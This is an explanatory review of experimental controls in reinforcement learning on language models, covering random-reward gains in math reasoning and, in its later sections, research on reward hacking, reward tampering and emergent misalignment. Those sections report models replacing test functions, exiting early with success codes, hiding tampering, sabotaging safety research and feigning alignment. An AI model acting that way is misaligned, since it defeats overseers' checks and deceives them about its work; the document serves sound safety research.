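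With a correctness reward, the original and reversed arms are rarely symmetrical, because most questions have many more wrong answers than right ones. On a question with ten options, a model that guesses already earns the reversed reward 90% of the time, so training can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 90 in the original arm. Reversed runs may also differ greatly from each other, with one model choosing a particular wrong option and another writing nonsense. If their rewards are equally high but their answers have little in common, *D* and *N* mean little, and the separate rates are more informative. Using questions with only two options or rewarding one specific wrong answer makes the arms more symmetrical.

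Removing a component may change nothing because another component is enough to produce the behavior, as with the two redundant bonuses described earlier. If the behavior persists whichever single component is removed, but the untrained model doesn't show it, there is reason to suspect redundancy. The solution, as before, is to remove the components both separately and together. Krishnamachari recommends this factorial design more generally for detecting interactions.

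Finally, the model may never have produced the behavior during training, so the reward had nothing to act on. A run with 1,000 updates of 64 answers each samples 64,000 answers. If the starting model shows the behavior once in a million answers, there is a 94% chance that it never appears, unless training on other answers makes it more common. The rate will then be zero in every arm, and the reward will seem harmless. Researchers can detect this problem by checking the training logs for examples of the behavior. They can avoid it by starting from a model that already shows the behavior occasionally, perhaps after fine-tuning on a few examples, as Schulz did when he taught his model the rewarded answer before the experiment. The result then applies to models that already have the behavior, and it doesn't show whether the reward could have created it.

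### A checklist for published claims

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, divide the possible faults of a training experiment into four kinds: an unreliable estimate, a difference with some other cause, a result that doesn't carry over to the models of interest, and a treatment or measure that doesn't match the claim. These questions cover all four for a claim that a reward caused a behavior:

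1. **What was the comparison?** A trained model compared only with its untrained version can't support a claim about one part of the reward.
2. **Did the arms differ in anything else?** Look for changes in the prompts, the data, the number of updates or the effort spent on tuning.
3. **Did the altered reward reach the model?** The paper should report how often it changed the advantages, and in which direction.
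4. **How many runs were there per arm?** An error bar based on test questions leaves out the variation between runs. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which trained each model once, says so plainly.
5. **Are all the runs there?** Check for missing seeds, unexplained exclusions and checkpoints chosen by their test results.
6. **If the claim is "no effect", how large an effect could the experiment have missed?**
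7. **Did the reversed model stay competent, and did the behavior have room to move both ways?**
8. **Does the conclusion go beyond the models and tasks tested?** König and colleagues note that experiments on small models can't establish by themselves that a result holds for large ones.

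## Random and incorrect rewards in mathematical reasoning

The best-known experiment with these controls tested whether models get better at mathematics because training rewards correct answers. Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, under five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the model had scored 49.4% before this training.

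| What earned the reward | Gain in points | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| The untrained model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| A fair coin toss | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Without the other arms, the whole 29.1-point gain would have been attributed to rewarding correct answers. Rewarding answers by coin toss produced a gain of 21.4 points, so only 7.7 points seemed to depend on which answers earned the reward.

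For the incorrect-reward condition, Shao and colleagues kept only the training problems on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for repeating that answer. The model therefore trained on different, presumably harder problems than in the other conditions, so the reward was not the only difference.

The probability of a random reward made little difference in the end. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, while rewarding none had no effect. At 0.1%, only about one in 63 groups of 16 answers contains a reward, but GRPO then gives the rewarded answer an advantage of +3.87.

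Unlike Qwen, OLMo and Llama models stayed about the same or got worse when trained on random or incorrect rewards. In Wu and colleagues' *Mirage or Method?*, which used a variant of GRPO, a Llama model scored 32.5% on MATH-500 before training, 38.6% after training on correct answers and 26.8% after training on random rewards. Qwen's gains from random rewards therefore depended on some property of Qwen itself.

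### Code that nobody runs

Shao and colleagues' main candidate was a behavior they call *code reasoning*. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it. The model wrote a program and then predicted its output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code.

With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, less than half of the actual gain. With correct rewards, the share also rose at first but later fell, as the model got better at solving problems in words.

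Two experiments showed that writing more code can raise a model's score without any reward for correctness. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding Qwen for any answer that contained the word "python" also improved its accuracy, and after 20 training steps more than 99% of its answers used code.

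Shao and colleagues tested whether the code was necessary by combining each of three rewards with a ban on the word "python", so that an answer had to meet the original condition and avoid the word. The format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect-answer reward still raised the model's MATH-500 score by as much as before, but the gains on harder tests shrank. The correct-answer reward still worked. Code therefore seems to be a good explanation for the format result but not for the incorrect-answer result.

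They report no such test for random rewards, where it would have been most informative. The result would also have been hard to interpret, because a random reward combined with a ban on Python penalizes code and so is no longer random.

The ban had the opposite effect on a version of OLMo that used code in 98% of its answers but was right more often without code. The format and incorrect-answer rewards had made this model worse, but with the ban added, they raised its score by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively.

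Habits other than writing code also matter. Qwen2.5-Math often repeats itself, and a reward for avoiding long runs of repetition improved its scores but did little for most other models.

### How clipping can turn noise into a push

Coin-toss rewards can strengthen a habit, but not because most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it penalizes the answers that lose the toss. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalized ones, and the average advantage of a correct answer is zero.

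Shao and colleagues' explanation, as mentioned earlier, is clipping. Let *R* be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let *A* be the answer's advantage. For each token, training tries to increase

$$\min\big(R A,\ \text{clip}(R,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. The standard runs made eight updates on each batch, which is why clipping could matter:

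1. At the first update, *R* is 1 for every token and clipping does nothing. That update then raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others.
2. While *R* is between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages both affect the token. With random rewards, they cancel on average.
3. If *R* rises above 1.2, positive advantages stop having any effect, but negative ones still push the token down. The average push is downward.
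4. If *R* falls below 0.8, only positive advantages still have an effect, so the average push is upward.

Clipping makes the average update nonzero even though the average advantage is zero throughout, because it discards positive advantages in one region and negative advantages in the other.

Clipping favors tokens that were already very likely, because they can't reach their upper limit. For a token with a probability of 85%, that limit would be 102%, so clipping can push it up but never down. A token at 2% has limits of 1.6% and 2.4%, so clipping can push it either way, which holds it near its old probability. Over many batches, the model should come to favor what it already tended to write. Clipping has this effect in every model, but it helps only if the favored habits are good ones, as using Python was for Qwen2.5-Math.

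When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved accuracy on average. Two of their three methods avoided clipping by making only one update per batch, so those runs also had an eighth as many updates. The third method removed clipping from the code and kept the number of updates the same, but its results varied widely between seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

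Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the algorithm's role by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two alternatives to GRPO. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers and doesn't use clipping, while REBEL fits the model's probabilities to differences in reward. Both improved accuracy with correct rewards and left it roughly unchanged with random ones. With random rewards, GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another.

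They also tested GRPO on a choice between two options with the same average reward. It drifted toward whichever option had been more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic method these algorithms derive from, did not. Shao and colleagues' argument predicts this bias, which appeared here in a problem that doesn't involve language. The two language-model runs are weaker evidence because one rise and one fall could also be random drift.

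### Where the untrained model really started

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that most had understated how well the models performed before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. A better prompt, a suitable sampling temperature or a better program for extracting answers could have produced the same gains without changing the model.

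Shao and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone could raise the untrained model's score by about 19 points. The model scored 49.4% with its default prompt, 55.8% when the prompt just introduced a "Math Problem", and 61.6% and 63.2% with prompts from two other projects. It scored highest, at 68.8%, when they added a passage of "lorem ipsum", meaningless placeholder text. Random-reward training had brought the model to 70.8%, only 2 points higher.

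The readability of the answers can't explain this, because the answer-reading program could read only 84.1% of the answers written after the placeholder text, compared with 93.1% of those written after the prompt that scored 61.6%. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that the training results held across several prompts.

A low starting score inflates the gain in every arm by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the 7.7-point gap between correct and random rewards. But it changes how to interpret the 21.4 points that both arms gained. If irrelevant text can raise the score by 19.4 points, a gain of that size needn't mean the model has learned any mathematics.

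### Problems the model had seen before

Another possibility was *benchmark contamination*, which means that test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization*, tested for it by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they could reproduce the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
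| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Reasoning alone can't produce the answer when the missing text contains the question. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, it got 2% right.

Shao and colleagues had already noticed a similar pattern. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024, a high-school competition, by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, most of the gain from spurious rewards vanished. Each test has only 30 questions, so a difference of a few points means little, but the smaller gain on AIME 2025 is consistent with the pattern.

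Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the newly generated arithmetic problems described earlier, which could not have leaked. They trained Qwen on 700 problems at each of two difficulty levels. Neither random nor reversed rewards reliably helped. Only correct rewards produced steady gains, and they raised Qwen's performance above the untrained model's best of 16 attempts.

The results with random rewards now supported the usual view that correct rewards matter. Wu and colleagues concluded that Qwen's earlier gains came from memory rather than mathematical ability, since a capable model should have improved on the new problems too. That conclusion goes a little far, because the problems were not only new but also pure arithmetic with long decimal answers, and the reward gave partial credit. Random rewards may have failed because the model had no useful habit for this kind of problem.

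Their other evidence has a similar weakness. After random-reward training, Qwen's answers to MATH-500 overlapped heavily with its answers before training (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1), while its answers to the five-step arithmetic problems overlapped much less (0.25). They interpreted the high overlap as a sign of recall. But correct rewards produced almost the same contrast (0.56 against 0.23), so the type of problem may explain much of the difference.

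*Mirage or Method?* tested models on problems that they could often solve but had not memorized. One such set asks models to apply newly defined mathematical operations. Neither Qwen nor Llama could complete any of these problems when given truncated versions, but both often found a correct answer to the full problems within several attempts. Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on this set and raised Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. They made almost no difference on a set of puzzles that were very hard for both models.

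Wu and colleagues concluded that familiarity with the kind of task matters more than contamination. Their results don't fully fit this conclusion, because rewarding incorrect answers lowered both models' scores on a third set of problems they also class as familiar. But the Llama result in particular is hard to explain by leaked test problems.

### The clipping account under attack

Chen and colleagues rejected both explanations in December 2025. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with clipping and several times without it. Accuracy could fall with clipping and often rose without it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had found.

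They also measured clipping in this model and found that it affected about 0.1% of tokens, and never more than 0.2%. From the experiment's settings, they calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction is too small to teach the model anything.

The calculation is less decisive than the experiment. With random rewards, the ordinary part of the update points in a different direction each time and tends to cancel out, whereas the clipping correction may keep pointing the same way. Over *n* updates, a steady push adds up to *n* times its size, but random pushes add up to only about √*n* times theirs. A steady push one-seventeenth as large would match the random ones after about 300 updates. The true correction may be much smaller than one-seventeenth of the ordinary part and so take far longer, but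 the ratio alone doesn't rule clipping out.

Clipping did consistently affect *entropy*, a measure of how varied a model's answers are. During random-reward training, entropy rose without clipping and fell with it, as would be expected if the model were increasingly producing the kinds of answers it already gave most often. Accuracy could improve in either case, so a drop in entropy can't fully explain the gains.

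Chen and colleagues proposed that whether random rewards improve a model depends on how strong it is. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping. It then collapsed around step 150, when its updates became too large. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model didn't achieve similar gains, although it may well have seen the test problems, and neither did the 7-billion-parameter version when it trained on harder competition problems.

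These results show that contamination alone isn't enough to make random rewards work. It may still be necessary, because Chen and colleagues say the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

Their mathematical argument for the role of strength also leaves a gap. They calculate how much of the advantage that correct answers should receive is lost when a coin decides the rewards. If *k* of the *G* answers in a group are correct, the average loss is

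$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G}$$

When *k* of *G* answers are correct, the expected loss is *k*(*G* − *k*)/*G*, which is 1.75 for 14 correct answers out of 16 and 4 for 8 out of 16. Chen and colleagues infer that strong models suffer less damage and are more likely to improve. But an accurate reward would have given the correct answers this same total before division by the standard deviation, so the coin toss removes the whole signal on average, however strong the model is. The loss is also 1.75 when only 2 answers are correct. The formula helps explain why strong models have smoother training curves than middling ones, but not why they improve.

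The original version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, two months after the objection appeared, and the new abstract presented clipping as the explanation.

### Looking for memories inside the model

Qwen scored only 49.4% before training, though it may have already memorized the answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, suggest that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall, which would explain the low initial score. They looked for this switch inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

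The first measurement was *perplexity*, which is how unlikely a model considers a piece of text. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the answers to MATH-500 fell but its perplexity on the full text rose, so it was getting better at predicting the answers and worse at predicting the problems. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. One would expect this pattern if training had strengthened a shortcut from problem to answer only in Qwen.

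Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained Qwen into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see whether it would then answer correctly. Copying worked well up to layers 18–20 and abruptly stopped working at layer 21. They concluded that the middle layers trigger the memory and the later ones adapt to it. In Llama, copying hardly helped at any layer. They could also strengthen or weaken the effect in Qwen by scaling particular neurons up or down, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

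The study by Yan and colleagues is weakest in how it identifies memorized problems. They treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but some of those answers may have changed because the model used code more often or stopped repeating itself. Their comparison test on LiveMathBench, which hadn't leaked, suggests this. Accuracy there rose slightly, and the same problems improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

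A model that has only memorized answers should also fail when the numbers in a problem change. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solves familiar benchmark problems with different numbers, but stops using code when the same question is set in a new story. The model may have memorized ways of solving these problems as well as some of the answers.

### Wrong answers that were right

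The incorrect-answer arm had a more basic fault. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in the training set that Shao and colleagues had used for it, and found that eight were correct.

Some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers and the original answer key listed only one, or because the checking program didn't recognize that two expressions were equal. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, used a program to compare the supposedly wrong answers with this list, and had GPT-5 judge those that still seemed wrong. They then checked 100 of the remaining answers by hand and found none that were correct, which makes an error rate above 3% unlikely. The filtering removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

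When trained on the cleaned set of wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, 10 points lower on AIME, and 8.5 points lower on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded for boxing any answer at all. The model seems to learn little from wrong answers beyond the format, although the earlier 24.1-point gain had suggested it could learn almost as much from them as from correct ones.

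In Shao and colleagues' original experiment, models trained on incorrect answers scored 5 points lower on MATH-500 than models trained on correct ones. The gap widened to 9 points in Zhu and Kang's experiment, which used cleaner labels. Part of that increase may come from their learning rate, which was ten times as high.

With one attempt per problem, the cleaned arm still beat the untrained model. With several attempts, the untrained model scored up to 6.1 points higher. Training on wrong answers had made the model's first try more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve, a loss that single-attempt scores alone would not have revealed.

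Zhu and Kang also trained a model with random numbers as the answer key, and it scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. This doesn't contradict the gains from coin-toss rewards, because a random key leaves nearly all correct answers unrewarded, while a coin toss rewards correct and incorrect answers at the same rate.

The mislabeled answers don't affect the random arm, because a coin toss determines its rewards without using labels. But they show that even a simple manipulation check, such as reading 20 examples, can change how a control is interpreted.

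### The same answers and coin tosses for two models

By then, the proposed explanations for the random arm's results were clipping, contamination and the strength of the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* tested them with OLMo-2, whose developers have published copies saved at many points during its training. The paper compared a copy from the end of general pretraining with one from shortly after *mid-training* began, when the model learns from a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts.

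Each copy wrote answers to grade-school arithmetic problems that a program had generated, and coin tosses decided the rewards. Then both copies trained on both sets of answers, with the same rewards attached. There were 16 runs of each combination:

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
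| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from either set, although both copies had learned from identical text and rewards. Chen and colleagues' account depends on how many correct answers were rewarded by luck. That number was the same for both copies, so the account can't explain the difference, and something about the model being trained must matter too. The problems were new, so leaked answers can't explain the gains either.

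The paper's explanation is that mid-training had given the model abilities it didn't yet use reliably, and that some random updates happened to strengthen them. The experiment with meaningless questions described earlier is consistent with this, since random rewards helped only when the prompt still asked the model to solve a math problem.

If this is right, training with random rewards may measure what a model could do with a little more practice, whereas ordinary tests measure what it does now. The paper also proves that a random reward can't teach the model the answers. Replacing the answer key with a completely different one would not change a run with coin-toss rewards, because the training never uses the key.

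Applied to OLMo-2, the method suggests three stages:

| Stage of training | Average gain from correct rewards | Average gain from random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of mid-training | large | 26.8 points |

Early on, the model couldn't benefit from correct or random rewards. Later it could learn a lot from correct rewards but little from random ones, and at the start of mid-training it improved substantially with both. In tests on programming problems, these stages came in a similar order but at different times.

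The measurement is very noisy. The average gain of 26.8 points comes from eight runs, four of which improved sharply, reaching between 59.0% and 77.5%. With so few runs, the true share that would improve this sharply could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Across twelve checkpoints saved during mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three.

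The best runs shouldn't count as the result, even though they look more impressive than the averages. Choosing the best run requires the answer key, which brings back the information that random rewards were supposed to exclude. The paper's formal definition therefore uses the average.

### Points of agreement and open questions

Nobody in this debate recommends training models on random rewards, and correct rewards did better where the studies compared the two under the same conditions. Gupta and Joshi also find agreement that a strong existing habit can make accuracy rise even when the reward carries no information about correctness (a *J* of zero), and that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

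The role of clipping is still unclear. The two teams that turned it off got opposite results, even though both used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, groups of 16 answers, the same learning rate and MATH-500. Runs without clipping vary so much that a handful of seeds could easily produce either result. The teams also used different prompts, and this model is unusually sensitive to prompts.

Contamination probably explains part of Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but it is unclear how much. Random rewards can work without contamination, since they also produced gains on newly generated problems. But those gains came from other tasks and mostly from other models, so they can't show how many of Qwen's 21.4 points came from memory.

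An experiment that varied both factors could help settle this. It would train Qwen with and without clipping, using the same number of updates, and test it on leaked problems and on new ones of the same type and difficulty. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 16 runs in each arm if the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, which is plausible when clipping is off. Shao and colleagues report that one run takes about 24 hours on eight GPUs, so the two arms would need about 6,100 GPU-hours.

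Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers test new training methods on several model families and include spurious rewards as a routine control. To support a claim about mathematical ability, researchers should also run the control on problems written after the model's training data was collected, and measure the untrained model's score with the best prompt they can find.

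## Testing claims about cheating and misalignment

The controls used in the mathematics experiments to test whether a reward caused a desirable behavior can also test whether a reward caused an undesirable one. One common claim is that a reward led a model to cheat, for example by getting a program past its tests without solving the problem. Another is that learning to cheat made the model *misaligned* more broadly, so that it deceives people or sabotages oversight in situations unrelated to its training tasks.

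These claims need different comparisons. If researchers close the loophole that made cheating possible, they remove both the reward for cheating and the cheating itself. That tests the first claim well, but for the second, researchers still can't tell whether the wider damage came from the reward, from practice at cheating, or from how the model interpreted the cheating.

### A curriculum of small cheats

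Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early test of whether mild cheating leads to worse cheating. Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, first by echoing the user's political views and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Anthropic then tested the model, without training it there, in a setting where it could edit a version of its own training code to raise its reward, which is called *reward tampering*. The model did this in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

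At the first model's rate, the helpful model would have tampered about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference. But the helpful model skipped the whole curriculum, so it missed the practice with files and checklists and the extra updates, as well as the rewards for gaming. A removed arm would train a model on the same tasks without rewarding the gaming, and a random arm would shuffle the rewards among the answers to each task. Without these arms, the 45 cases show that the curriculum had an effect, but they don't show whether its incentives caused that effect.

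Anthropic tried something like a reversal. It took a model that had been through the curriculum and trained away its sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Tampering fell substantially, which links the two behaviors, but it remained more common than in models without the curriculum. However, like switching the hyperactive child's brain-wave rewards halfway, this tests whether later training can undo a habit. An arm that penalized sycophancy from the first update would test how the habit arose.

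Sycophancy is also hard to attribute to a reward, because some of it appears before a model is trained on any reward. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models saved at different stages of training. Every model that had only been pretrained deferred to a claim in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but present in every model after further training. Because that training changed both the data and the objective, this difference doesn't show that a reward caused the behavior.

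### One loophole, open and closed

In 2025, researchers built a much cleaner test as a benchmark for methods of preventing reward hacking. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems. A function called `run_tests()` graded each solution, but a loophole let the model replace it with its own version. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the loophole.

Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers, so a batch of 256 answers would contain an attempt only about once every four updates. Even so, after 200 updates with the loophole open, the model cheated in about 79% of test answers, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. Models trained without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time. Each result is an average over three seeds.

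The comparison has one flaw, because the prompts for the runs without the loophole also left out the function's name. Two other conditions in the benchmark make up for this. The researchers meant them as remedies, but they also work as control arms, since they kept the loophole open:

- In the *screening* runs, a perfect detector removed every cheating answer from the updates, so cheating earned nothing. The final rate was 0.9%.
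- In the *penalty* runs, the same detector made cheating costly, which reversed the incentive. The final rate was about 0%.

Cheating nearly disappeared when the loophole stayed available and only the treatment of cheating answers changed, which is good evidence that the reward caused it. The penalty runs add little to the screening runs here, because a rate that starts at 0.09% can hardly fall. There was no random arm, but the screening runs already show that training in this environment doesn't produce much cheating on its own.

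The screening runs also show how a behavior can spread without being rewarded directly. Answers that were correct but also replaced the tests still earned full reward, since they weren't cheating by the benchmark's definition. Attempts to replace the tests became more common, and some outright cheating occurred alongside them.

Outcomes were usually all or nothing. With a detector only 90% accurate, the penalty runs averaged 15% cheating because one run had learned to cheat. Three seeds are enough to show that an open loophole is dangerous, but too few to estimate reliably how often a partial remedy fails.

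An open loophole isn't always enough to make a model cheat, either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that earlier demonstrations typically relied on such prompts or on training examples of cheating. In those experiments, the prompt or the examples could also have caused the cheating, so the control has to keep them while closing the loophole.

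### Cheating after training on honest answers

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes a case in which cheating did not come from a faulty reward. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass the wrong test was to write a special case for it. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, it cheated in 28% of its answers.

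The researchers kept 146 honest answers, deleted the encouraging prompt, and fine-tuned the model on what was left. The model then cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the encouraging prompt during fine-tuning, the model cheated less.

Mislabeled answers are unlikely to explain the effect. One researcher read many of the answers and removed two or three cheats that the automatic judge had missed. The effect had also appeared in an earlier multiple-choice version, which didn't need a judge.

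The reasoning before each answer is the more likely source. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one passage, it considered adding a special case for the faulty test and then wrote an honest solution. Training on these passages without the prompt taught the model to think about the tests when nobody had asked it to.

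Commenters on the post disagreed about what this result shows about incentives. Turner, who had suggested the experiment, saw it as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever led to the reward, including bad reasoning. One commenter replied that this conflates two claims, that the reasoning a model writes down may affect what it learns and that the hidden causes of that reasoning may do so too. The experiment tests only the first, because the suspicious reasoning was in the text that the model learned to reproduce. Others found the result less surprising, since training on answers written under a prompt is a known way to make a model act as if the prompt were still there.

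Several commenters asked the researchers to add a control that trains on the honest answers without the reasoning. Some expected the extra cheating to disappear in that case. The researchers agreed that the test would be valuable.

The experiment includes a reversed arm, though the post doesn't call it that. Keeping only honest answers works like a reward of 1 for honesty and 0 for cheating. In the reversed arm, the researchers trained only on cheating answers. With the encouraging prompt deleted, cheating rose in both arms, but more in the reversed one. So there was a directional effect, as the usual view of incentives predicts, and a non-directional effect large enough to outweigh it. An arm trained on unfiltered answers would help measure both effects.

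Which effect is stronger depends on the model. Training on the same honest answers reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often before training, but by less than when the prompt stayed in place. These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

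### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) popularized the idea that narrow misbehavior can spread. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*.

The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a class. The effect did not appear, so neither the flawed code, the number of updates, nor practice at writing such code is enough to cause it. The difference apparently came from the purpose the request gave for writing the code.

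The training was supervised and had no reward to reverse, so this result isn't evidence about incentives, although it is sometimes taken that way. The control changed the meaning of the act without changing any incentive to perform it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) came closest to a true reversal. They used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini on requests for code and for health, legal and car-repair advice. A grader model rewarded accurate answers in some arms and inaccurate answers in others. Models rewarded for inaccurate answers gave increasingly misaligned responses to 44 prompts chosen to elicit misalignment, while models rewarded for accurate answers did not.

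The accurate arm rules out reinforcement learning on these topics and the mere presence of accuracy in the reward as causes. In the supervised studies, another model had been told to write the bad answers, so the trained model might have copied that model's attitude along with its mistakes. This experiment answers that objection because its reward is a single number, which conveys no attitude.

The experiment still lacks a random arm, which would show whether damage to the model can produce some of the misaligned answers by itself. The models became less coherent as training on inaccurate answers went on, so Wang and colleagues evaluated the latest checkpoint with under 5% incoherent answers. This rule may have given the arms different amounts of training, although the accurate models presumably stayed coherent and so trained at least as long.

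Rewarding bad advice is also different from leaving a loophole open. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

### When the prompt allows the exploit

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained models in some of Anthropic's coding environments that had loopholes, such as letting a program exit with a success code before any test had run. Models that learned such exploits went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users, and pretend to be aligned. When the system prompt said during training that the exploit was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*, the models still learned it but were much less misaligned in other ways.

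The reward and the exploit it reinforced were the same with either prompt, so rewarding an exploit is not enough to produce broad misalignment. The result also depends on how the prompt describes the exploit, much as the result of training on insecure code depended on the request. The reward still matters, because without it the models would have been unlikely to learn the exploit.

The improvement may also occur because the model ties whatever it learns to its training prompt, and so behaves better in tests where that prompt is absent. A suitable placebo would be a neutral prompt of similar length that is also used in training and removed for testing.

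*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, using five runs per condition. On a misalignment score from 0 to 1, the runs that learned to cheat under an ordinary prompt ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with a prompt calling the exploit acceptable also learned to cheat, but their scores were close to those of models that never learned to. In the arm that removed the incentive, they used a version of the environment with every known exploit patched.

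How good that arm is depends on the tests. If they were still wrong after the patch, nearly every answer would have failed, leaving few updates and a control close to the untrained model. The cheating runs also stop updating, as Jose and Stastny note, but only once every answer in a group cheats successfully. Yoked runs would show how much misalignment comes from the updates they receive before then. (Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model beforehand, through documents, that exploits were acceptable. This did not prevent the misalignment.)

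An earlier replication was less clear. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reported results for four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Cheating was easy to produce in most settings, but misalignment was inconsistent. Several details show why the controls matter:

- **The control drifted.** For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, runs with the exploits disabled also became slightly more misaligned. Comparing the cheating model with its untrained version would have attributed that drift to cheating.
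- **Seeds differed widely.** In one test, a model could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. Two Olmo runs that differed only in their seed did so in 65% and 39% of trials.
- **Some comparisons changed two things.** In the experiments that described the exploits in the prompt, the control runs had a KL penalty of 0.02, while some of the cheating runs had none.
- **Inoculation showed no clear benefit.** On two tests, misalignment was highest with prompts that allowed the exploit. But each of the six prompts had only one run, so the seed could explain this too.

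Another team trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide variety of exploitable tasks, using reinforcement learning alone. Both models learned to cheat often but showed essentially no wider misalignment. The team then reversed the inoculation by telling the models that cheating was unsafe and unacceptable while still rewarding it. If cheating leads to wider misalignment because the model sees it as wrong, this should have raised the misalignment scores, but they hardly changed. The models aren't immune to misalignment, since both develop it after supervised training on bad examples.

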